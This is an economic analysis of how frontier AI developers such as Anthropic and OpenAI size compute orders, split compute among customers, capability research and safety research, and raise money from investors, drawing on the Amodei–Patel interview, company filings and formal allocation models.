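The $800 billion figure makes the position sound more fragile than it is, because it is based on Anthropic spending all its expected revenue on compute. By the ratio in Amodei's simplified example, $1 trillion of revenue needs only $667 billion of capacity, so revenue could fall by a third before it no longer covered the cost of compute. Fivefold growth is a much stronger example of the risk, because revenue would be $250 billion and no plausible margin or cash reserve would cover the shortfall.

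At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's general policy is to plan around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, according to EconoTimes, meaning he sees about a one in ten chance of slower growth. If he means that Anthropic orders only the capacity it would use in that scenario, the policy is far more cautious than the newsvendor rule, which sets the order at the 33rd percentile when p is 1.5. That order would be right only if each dollar of unused capacity hurt as much as losing $4.50. More likely he means that Anthropic should be able to pay its bills even in that scenario. For the confident company in the example, the first reading gives an order of 60 and the second gives 220.

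Amodei was also defending himself against a comparison with larger companies. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, set his remarks beside Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet's to spend up to $185 billion, when Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centres. Amodei told Patel that some rivals didn't understand the risks they were taking and had "not written down the spreadsheet", but he named no one and offered no evidence. He also said Anthropic could afford to order more than a typical developer because its business customers are less fickle than consumers and its margins are better.

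### Patel's objection

Patel thought that someone who expects transformative AI soon should order much more compute. He said that if he had a country of real geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run them. He estimated that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do most of their work would repay even an enormous order. He thought even someone at the slow end of Amodei's one-to-three-year range should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029.

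Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was buying a trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said that nobody could make $10 trillion of compute for the middle of 2027. Amodei sees diminishing returns in research too, where raising the share of a company's compute used for training from 50% to 70% makes the training budget only 1.4 times larger. Patel wasn't persuaded, since even the diminished return on a genius could be very high.

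Amodei answered Patel's figure for 2029 by adding up the whole industry's orders. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple each year, reaching 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. A gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He told Patel that his forecast implied exactly this spending. If three or four companies share it, each would pay roughly $1 trillion a year in 2029, two years after the date of the order he refused. So the two men may disagree more about when to buy than about how much.

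Patel objected that these figures were for the industry. He guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. Amodei said that was too small but wouldn't give a number, so outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic's orders fitted his forecast. The contracts Anthropic later published allow a partial check.

With p = 1.5, the ordering rule justifies the large order only if the chance of tenfold growth is at least two-thirds. Amodei gave only about even odds that the country of geniuses would exist within one to three years, so the order fails the test even if Patel is right that revenue would follow immediately. Patel's best reply is that p could be higher. If a dollar of compute could run a genius whose work sold for $5, a one in five chance would be enough, and Amodei's even odds would easily justify the order. The decision would then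 depend on how much of that value Anthropic could keep despite competition, and whether it could survive being wrong half the time. Patel never says what should happen to the company if it is wrong, which a lender would want to know.

### The $25 trillion answer

GATE, an economic model built by Epoch AI, leads to an even bolder answer than Patel's. In the model, investment in compute produces more capable AI, which automates work and raises output, and some of that output pays for more compute. Epoch AI reports that GATE's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, around a fifth of the world's yearly output, but calls the result dubious. The four largest American spenders will invest about 3% of that amount in 2026.

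A sum that would be best for a whole economy can still be a bad one for any company in it, because a developer doesn't keep the gains that go to users. Epoch AI's own doubts are that nobody knows what the returns will be, and that a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, so an overestimate would be extremely expensive. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers didn't take the figure seriously. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns from each step before paying for the next.

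Bigger steps also take longer, because each scale of spending runs into a slower kind of construction. These are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025.

| Size of investment | Main constraint | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
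| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

Lead times matter because uncertainty about revenue compounds over time. In the worked example, a developer that had to order one year ahead would face possible revenues of $100 billion, $50 billion or $30 billion. If it ordered for the best case and got the worst, it would lose $37 billion. If it had to order two years ahead, the same mistake would lose it $577 billion. A company that can get capacity a year sooner can therefore safely order for a much more optimistic forecast.

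Epoch AI concluded that longer lead times would slow growth in compute. One laboratory would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied. Epoch AI acknowledged that builders can sometimes work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far the slowdown hasn't shown up in spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. But Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

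### What happened in 2026

Amodei guessed in February that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during the year, but at first it sped up. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company recorded nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025. By the end of that year, revenue was running at $10 billion a year. The company claimed a rate of $47 billion by May, and third-quarter sales were running at $68 billion a year.

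Anthropic didn't have enough compute. The clearest sign is that it spent $5 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter compute bill on short-term capacity. Between May and October it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. One of them costs $1.25 billion a month, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions new usage limits that annoyed many customers, but links them to subsidized prices, so they are weaker evidence of a shortage.

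Amodei still looks right to have refused the $1 trillion order, even after a year in which the boldest forecast, tenfold growth, roughly came true. Anthropic's sales grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters. If they kept growing at that pace, they would reach a yearly rate of about $100 billion in the last quarter of 2026, in line with tenfold growth, and about $460 billion a year later. The $667 billion order would then lose about $200 billion a year, and the $1 trillion order more than $500 billion.

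The middle order looks too small on the same path, because it supports only $250 billion of revenue. Customers also wanted more than Anthropic sold, since it couldn't sell capacity it didn't have. A somewhat larger order would probably have earned more than it cost. But the shortage led only to some lost sales and a small quarterly loss, and Anthropic could correct the mistake within months by paying more for capacity.

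### What Anthropic has signed

The company responded with much larger orders, most of which first became public in its October prospectus. In September, *Anthropic IPO Preview* had found only about $180 billion in orders in the company's own announcements. Since then, journalists have published very different totals, mainly because they added up different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
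| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $417 billion | Capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from all the main partners |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus leases and the later capacity |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the filing of 10 November |

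Kahn seems to have reached $750 billion by adding the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic, and $150 billion, the top estimate for the later capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the October total at about $800 billion. Anthropic was also still signing contracts while people were estimating these totals. Its agreement with Google dates from March, but the two companies kept amending it through October.

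Even the largest total excludes the later capacity from Google, worth an extra $125 billion to $150 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that the table of obligations in the early November filing omits it. Including it brings Anthropic's commitments to more than $1 trillion. These payments run until 2045, whereas the order Amodei refused in February was for $1 trillion every year.

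Anthropic expects its computing orders to cost $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months and about $117 billion a year after that. In the worked example, that yearly amount lies between the small order of 60 and the middle order of 167. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar spent, it would support sales of about $176 billion a year, which Anthropic would reach before the end of 2027 if it kept growing at its recent pace. The orders show that Anthropic expects very fast growth, but they don't require trillions in revenue, and Anthropic can still add to them.

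### How much each company could lose

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Its costs other than compute were running at about $31 billion a year in the third quarter. If its sales stayed at $68 billion a year, and it cut no spending, raised no money and paid everything on schedule, its cash would last until about the end of 2028. If sales halved, the cash would run out in the spring of that year. Both estimates are rough and leave out the proceeds of the share sale. On these estimates, Anthropic could probably survive a year's delay in growth, which is the case Amodei was worried about, but not a lasting stagnation.

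OpenAI publishes no such accounts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in contracts signed by OpenAI, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and $671.5 billion for Anthropic on the same basis. Most of Anthropic's contracts bind it whether or not it needs the capacity, while OpenAI hasn't disclosed most of its cancellation terms. 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein estimated OpenAI's known contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030, with yearly costs peaking at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI is still adding contracts, and in November it ordered 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. At Amodei's rough price per gigawatt, that would cost $27 billion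 to $41 billion.

OpenAI's own plans are larger than its known contracts. In February, it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, but a July presentation puts compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. In the presentation, OpenAI projects that its revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it will spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in over those years.

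Meeting that revenue forecast would require growth of about 77% a year, far less than the threefold growth in the worst case of the worked example. But the plan leaves little room for error. If revenue stayed at $36 billion for a second year and then followed the same path a year late, OpenAI would lose $314 billion of sales by 2030. With spending unchanged, its cash shortfall would more than double. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February. Even with November's reported $11 billion, that is less than half of what the plan uses up when everything goes well. The size of the loss OpenAI could survive depends mostly on how long its investors and suppliers stay patient.

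The big technology companies have other businesses that can pay for their mistakes. For 2026, Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027. This investment is using up most of the cash their businesses produce. They had $62 billion left after investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each invested more cash than their businesses produced.

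Alphabet, Google's parent, has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that haven't started. Its total is larger than Anthropic's, but its income is larger too. In the third quarter it invested $51.4 billion, which was $9.1 billion more than its businesses produced. They therefore produced about $42 billion before investment, or $169 billion at a yearly rate.

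| Company | Commitments | Yearly income | Commitments ÷ income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $1,076 billion | $169 billion of cash before investment | 6 |
| Anthropic | $901 billion | $68 billion of revenue | 13 |
| OpenAI | $730 billion | $36 billion of revenue | 20 |

The comparison makes the two developers look stronger relative to Alphabet than they are, because Alphabet's figure is what it has left after paying staff and other running costs, while theirs is total revenue. But their revenue is growing much faster. Alphabet's shareholders can still lose a great deal, and its market value fell by almost $500 billion after its October results, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). A cash loss of that size would put Anthropic out of business, but a lower share price doesn't stop Alphabet from paying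 its suppliers.

Meta's commitments exceed $800 billion, and nearly half of that is for data-centre leases that haven't begun, some of them payable over 30 years. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed to spend more than $3 trillion, according to Bloomberg figures in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, since Meta's total includes consumer gadgets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licences for media content.

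Oracle looks the most exposed of the five. *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (中财网, 2026) reports that Oracle has $260 billion of leases that haven't started, nearly seven times the lease liabilities already on its books. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's large cloud contracts usually last five to eight. Oracle has warned investors that it could come under pressure if customers don't renew. If OpenAI has ordered too much, Oracle may be paying for the buildings long after OpenAI stops using them.

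## Dividing capacity between customers, research and safety

A developer that expects transformative AI soon uses some of its computing capacity to serve customers, mainly because their payments fund the next year's compute. Without that need for revenue, it might put all its capacity into research, because it expects the next model to be worth far more than this year's sales.

### Why a believer still sells

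In the simplified numbers that Amodei gave Patel, a dollar of compute that serves customers brings in $3. Suppose a company cares only about how much research it does, and spends all its income on the next year's compute. A dollar of this year's compute then gives it either $1 of research now or $3 of research next year. Serving customers is better if next year's research has more than a one in three chance of still mattering. In the earlier example, transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first year, so a dollar of compute that serves customers yields $2.25 of useful research on average.

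This calculation ignores salaries and assumes customers will buy all the capacity at that price. It also assumes they will stay if the models stop improving, though Amodei thinks they would leave. Investors, rather than customers, could pay for next year's compute, but they usually want to see sales first. The conclusion still holds for a wide range of dates when the technology might arrive. Only a company that thinks the technology is probably less than a year away has good reason to stop selling, because it may never need next year's compute.

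### Amodei's half-and-half split

Amodei's example company splits $100 billion of compute evenly between customers and training, and makes a $50 billion profit on $150 billion of revenue. In practice the split depends on demand, because capacity customers don't want goes to research. The table extends his example to other levels of demand, in billions of dollars.

| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit |
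|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 |

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, when it might have AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" and every reason to reinvest. Amodei said that profit in this industry mostly reflects errors in predicting demand, and doesn't mean a company has stopped investing. A company that underestimates demand makes a large profit but has little compute left for research, while one that overestimates it does a lot of research at a loss. However, a developer can also turn customers away to protect its research, so demand limits how much compute customers use but doesn't determine it.

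Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% share of compute for research as fixed. He argued that if more research compute speeds up progress, and progress is as valuable as Amodei believes, the company should go above 50% and give up the profit. In his view, taking a profit amounts to admitting that other companies can do more with the money. Amodei replied that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of research compute adds about the same improvement. The extra $20 billion needed for a 70% share might therefore do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

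If returns to research are logarithmic, the company should devote less than 100% of its compute to research, but not necessarily 50%. The split is right when the last dollar of research compute is worth $3, which is what a customer would pay for it. Spending $50 billion on research meets that condition if doubling research compute is worth about $104 billion. If a doubling is worth $146 billion, the company should spend $70 billion, so someone who values progress 40% more than Amodei's example implies should choose the split that Patel suggested.

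Amodei's logarithm also describes model performance, and income may rise faster than performance. Suppose each tenfold increase in research compute triples what the company can earn the following year. Moving $20 billion from customers to research then costs $60 billion of sales now and raises next year's revenue by 17%. The move pays for itself if next year's revenue would have exceeded about $345 billion without it, or 2.3 times this year's. A company that expects tenfold growth, and has the capacity to serve it, should accept Patel's argument. A company that expects a long revenue lag has good reason to keep the split nearer to half.

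### Research speed in a formal model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts the same choice into equations. A laboratory divides its compute K into shares i for customers, x for capability research and s for safety research, with

i + x + s = 1.

Capability, F, then rises at the speed

φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

The elasticity ε measures how strongly research speed depends on research compute. If ε is one half, speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% then makes research 18% faster. The factor φ(F) represents AI speeding up its own research. It grows as the models improve, so the same compute produces faster progress.

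The paper applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a laboratory goes from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory takes 18 months, giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and by the end a given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. With ε at one half, the equations give the following completion times for other research shares:

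| Share for capability research | Months to the end |
|---|---|
| 25% | 22.1 |
| 50% | 18.0 |
| 70% | 16.2 |
| 100% | 14.4 |

Dropping every customer and all safety research would save less than four months. If speed rose in full proportion to compute (ε = 1), it would save five. The effect is small because total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so a laboratory with a small research share soon has as much research compute as one with a large share had a few months earlier. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing at this rate whatever the laboratory sells. A real company with no customers would struggle to pay for that growth, so even four months is probably too generous. (Whether a few months' lead is worth having depends on rivals.)

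AI that does research strengthens the case for giving research a larger share of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labour, each extra dollar of research compute becomes 46% more valuable, because there are more ideas to test, and the company should double its research compute too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that continues, Anthropic should want much more research compute, but research's share of the total need not rise, because better models also attract more customers, who also need compute.

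### How much should go to safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses almost the same model to work out how much compute a regulator should require a laboratory to devote to safety. The regulator wants to minimize the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. It is willing to let customers lose up to 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, and to delay any advance in capability by up to a year. The calculation leaves out the laboratory's profits, so the result is the amount of compute that would be best for safety within those limits, and a company might well choose to devote less.

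In the model, safety research builds up knowledge, and each unit of knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the usual learning comes from the AI models the laboratory already runs and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety research, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

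If the benefit from each use grows with the square root of the compute it receives, the best plan gives each use a share proportional to the square of its weight. The weight for safety is the danger still ahead multiplied by the productivity of safety research. The weight for capability research depends on the value of further progress and how quickly compute produces it, and the weight for customers depends on the amount of compute and the quality of the models. If the weights for research, safety and customers are 2, 1 and 1, the shares are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. A laboratory should therefore give safety a large share if much of the danger lies ahead and safety research is productive.

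Suppose first that the shares stay constant and all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. The value of customers' services is also proportional to the square root of their compute, so an 11.5% loss of value reduces their share from 45% to 0.885² × 45%, or 35.2%. Safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, used as an input to the model. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the same change in shares reduces it to 16%.

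Spending the safety compute early works better. The best plan that changes safety's share only once gives safety 25.8% of compute until capability is three tenths of the way to its final level, and 5% after that, which reduces the 75% to 52%. A plan with twelve stages starts by giving safety more than a third of all compute, returns to 5% by the halfway point, and reduces the 75% to 51%. As long as nothing else constrains the two shares, safety compute should fall by at least 10% a month relative to customers' compute.

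Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, while knowledge gained late protects against very little of it, even though the danger is greatest near the end. A given cut in customers' share also hurts them more later, when the laboratory has more compute and better models. On this argument, an organization that expects transformative AI in 18 months should already be spending heavily on safety, and should plan to spend a smaller share on it as the date approaches.

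The result depends on the assumption that the danger ends when capability reaches its final level. If the danger continued, safety's share would still decline, but more slowly. The result also depends on the assumptions that what the laboratory learns about weaker models stays useful for stronger ones, and that the speed of learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, regardless of the total. If the part of learning that needs compute instead grew with the square root of total compute, growth in compute would no longer favour early spending.

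I would be most doubtful about the assumption that safety research is equally productive throughout.

Safety researchers often need a capable model to study, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Amodei's view that today's models have already made their work far more productive. The best plan would shift towards later spending only if productivity more than tripled over the 18 months. Such an increase is hard to rule out because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

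The extra safety compute could also come from capability research. In Gan's constant plan, each percentage point taken from research delays the end by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. Taking the compute from customers sacrifices less in the main case, where they can use all the compute that research frees at the end. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of all compute, taking it from research sacrifices less, because losing a percentage point then slows research less.

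### What the companies spend

Anthropic appears to be above that level. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for customers, would put research at 80%, but the research figure probably covers more than compute. If the $2.4 billion is the customers' part of the $8.9 billion compute bill, the remaining $6.5 billion is 73% of the bill. Gan also derives 73% from Anthropic's filing, as a minimum for everything except paying customers.

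Gan also collects estimates for earlier years.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

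Anthropic can afford such a split because its customers paid about $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving them, compared with $3 in Amodei's example. At $3, the same split would have produced about $7 billion in revenue, less than the compute bill.

High margins also make research more expensive, since each dollar of compute used for research gives up more revenue from customers. If Anthropic could have sold more capacity at the same price, the logarithmic rule implies that it valued a doubling of research compute at about $31 billion, nearly twice its revenue for the half-year. This estimate is probably too high, because new customers might have paid less and some of the $6.5 billion went to other things. Anthropic seems to value extra research above the sales it gives up. Gan reaches a similar conclusion from the filing, in which Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab"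 and reports that demand has exceeded its capacity. Part of the value Anthropic places on research may come from staying ahead of rivals.

The closest figures for OpenAI in 2026 cover all research and development, including salaries. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, reports that this spending was $8.6 billion in the first quarter and that the gross margin was 39%. On revenue of $5.7 billion, that margin implies that serving customers cost about $3.5 billion, so research and development cost 2.5 times as much. The ratio for Anthropic is about four if Kahn's $9.7 billion covers all its research costs.

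Relative to revenue, however, OpenAI spends far more on research than Anthropic, about $1.50 per dollar of sales against 60 cents, so it depends much more on investors to fund that research. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the second quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion (CBINEWS, 2026, *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧*). OpenAI's research share in 2025 was about half, as in Amodei's model of a profitable company, but OpenAI is still far from profitable.

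### Published safety shares and what they hide

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research used 73% of all compute that week, safety used about 4% of the total. That is close to the 5% that Gan assumes for a laboratory without regulation, and less than a third of the 14.8% in the constant plan.

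IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. This is reasonable, because a team that studies a model's inner workings may need many people and few chips. The figure also covers a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together, and that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

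OpenAI's best-known figure is its 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The pledge was for a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's compute has since grown tenfold, that amount is now 2% of the total. In 2024, Bengio and other AI researchers called for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Ordinary accounting makes all these shares hard to compare. Gan's 73% for Anthropic includes free users and the company's own use of Claude as well as research. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of free users, so its research share could change a lot depending on where it counts them. AI agents that do research are also hard to classify, because running them uses compute in much the same way as serving a customer. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the July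 week.

The line between safety and capability research is also unclear. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting ambiguous work as capability research, because a company under pressure to show a high safety share could otherwise relabel its existing work as safety research.

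Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to regularly publish independently audited breakdowns of their compute use. Their made-up example gives 64% to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to other research, 4% to filters that block misuse and 7% to idle chips. A company that reported only "customers" and "research" would have to count filters and idle chips as one or the other, so it could change its reported research share by several percentage points without moving any compute.

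## Raising money from investors who expect less

A developer that expects transformative AI soon and spends more than its customers pay has to raise the difference from investors, most of whom expect less of AI. They therefore offer less for the developer's shares than it thinks the shares are worth. The developer could wait until events change their minds, but by then transformative AI may already exist and the money may come too late to matter.

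### The cost of selling cheap shares

Suppose investors value a company at $500 billion, and it wants to raise $50 billion. With the new money it will be worth $550 billion, so the new investors receive 50/550 of the shares, or 9.1%. The insiders (the founders and managers, acting for the existing shareholders) see a 50% chance that transformative AI will make the company worth $5 trillion, and otherwise expect it to be worth $200 billion. Their expected value is $2.6 trillion, more than five times the investors' figure. An investor who agreed about the two outcomes would value the company at $500 billion only if they put the chance of success at one in sixteen.

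The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf analysed share sales of this kind in 1984. Let V be what insiders think the company is worth without the new money, P what investors think it is worth, E the amount raised, and b the net gain from whatever the money makes possible. After the sale, the existing shareholders own P/(P + E) of a company worth V + E + b. The sale makes them better off only if

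b > E × (V/P − 1).

If investors and insiders agree on the company's value, any project with a positive gain is worth funding. But in the example, the gain, b, has to exceed 50 × (2,600/500 − 1), or $210 billion. A company with undervalued shares may therefore turn down projects that are well worth doing.

The believer gains by having the money a year earlier. To clear the $210 billion hurdle, the head start has to raise the chance of success from 50% to 55.4%. Suppose the technology has a 25% chance of arriving in the coming year, as in the earlier examples, and that if it does, having the money in time raises the company's chance of success from 50% to 75%. The overall chance then rises to about 56%, and the company should sell, because its existing shareholders end up with slightly more on average, $2,636 billion instead of $2,600 billion. If the chance of arrival in that year were below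 about 22%, they would do better to wait for a higher price.

Expecting transformative AI sooner is a reason to accept a lower price for shares. The return needed to justify selling them also rises with the amount raised, so the company has a reason to sell only enough shares to fund itself until investors are likely to pay more.

This arithmetic covers only money. An organization that wants to be first, or to make AI safe, may care more about control, which it can keep while selling shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust can generally choose a majority of the directors.

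### Why insiders prefer debt, and why a believer should be careful with it

Myers and Majluf showed that insiders who think their shares are undervalued will spend the company's own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. A lender receives a fixed sum however well the company does, so disagreement between the lender and the insiders about the company's prospects matters much less.

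Suppose the company borrows the $50 billion at 12% for three years and has to repay about $70 billion. The table shows the existing shareholders' average wealth in billions of dollars. The chance of success is 56% in every case where the company gets the money now.

| Choice | Average wealth of existing shareholders |
|---|---|
| Wait a year | 2,600 |
| Sell shares now at the investors' price | 2,636 |
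| Sell shares now at the price insiders think fair | 2,850 |
| Borrow now, and always repay | 2,830 |

Borrowing looks $194 billion better than selling cheap shares. But lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand their money back. If the loan falls due before the revenue arrives and nobody will renew it, the lenders take the company and the existing shareholders lose nearly $5 trillion they would otherwise have received. An increase of four percentage points in the risk of this happening cancels the advantage of borrowing.

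A believer runs this risk because revenue lags behind the technology. The earlier table of dates and lags gives a 45% chance that the technology arrives within three years but its revenue does not. The company would then have working transformative AI and a $70 billion bill it might be unable to pay. If lenders refused to renew about one loan in six in that situation, selling shares would have been better than borrowing. Debt is safest for a believer with enough cash to repay it, but such a company has less need to borrow.

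Myers and Majluf also explained why a share sale can lower the share price. Investors know that insiders are keenest to sell when the shares are overpriced, so they take a sale as bad news. This explanation assumes that insiders know something investors don't, which is only partly true of AI developers. Rijo quotes a warning, added to Anthropic's prospectus between October and November, that the company might "imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. An investor who has read that warning and remains unimpressed already has the facts, so more disclosure won't change their mind, though higher sales might.

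Anthropic itself has borrowed little. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it had $6.2 billion of debt when it listed. The article adds that borrowing has become more expensive, partly because lenders fear AI companies have taken on too much debt. But Anthropic's compute commitments already expose it to much of the same risk as debt, and other companies have borrowed on its behalf. capefearadvisors found that a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and that the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

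Anthropic has also used convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon invested $8 billion in them between 2023 and 2025. The lender has a claim to repayment if the company does badly and shares in the gains if it does well, so the notes are expensive for a company that succeeds. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) attributes the net loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had to revalue the notes because the company's value had risen. The charge roughly measures how much the noteholders gained by investing when Anthropic was worth far less.

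### Products as proof

Investors who don't expect transformative AI will still fund a company for results they can check, such as sales, customers and products that arrive on time. An organization that does expect it can therefore raise a lot of money with a product that will be useless after the transformation.

Suppose a new product leads investors to value the company at $800 billion instead of $500 billion. The company can then raise $50 billion by selling 5.9% of its shares instead of 9.1%. At the insiders' valuation, the difference is worth about $93 billion. A product that cost $2 billion and earned nothing would pay for itself if it raised the investors' valuation by just over $4 billion, or less than 1%.

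This only works if the company delivers what it promised. A company that tells investors it will earn money from advertising has to start selling advertisements, or they will doubt its next forecast. If a broken promise lowered the valuation to $400 billion, raising $50 billion would cost existing shareholders another $59 billion by the insiders' estimate. Once a company has used a product to raise money, it may have to keep building that product even if it now expects transformative AI sooner.

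Building the product also takes engineers' and managers' time. In the example, each percentage point in the chance of success is worth $48 billion, so the $93 billion gain disappears if building the product lowers that chance by about two points. A believer should prefer products that other staff can build or that teach its researchers something.

Anthropic's prospectus contains plenty that a cautious investor can check. Rijo reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, including about 250 that brought in more than $10 million. The company also spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, according to Garfinkle. Mowshowitz thinks the company tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible while still claiming a grand mission, but that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI.

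Its valuation has moved roughly in line with its sales. At the end of May, investors valued it at $965 billion, 21 times the $47 billion a year that the company gave as its revenue. In November it listed at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annual revenue rate in the third quarter. This is consistent with investors paying for sales they could see, but they may also have become more optimistic about AI for the same reasons that customers bought more of it.

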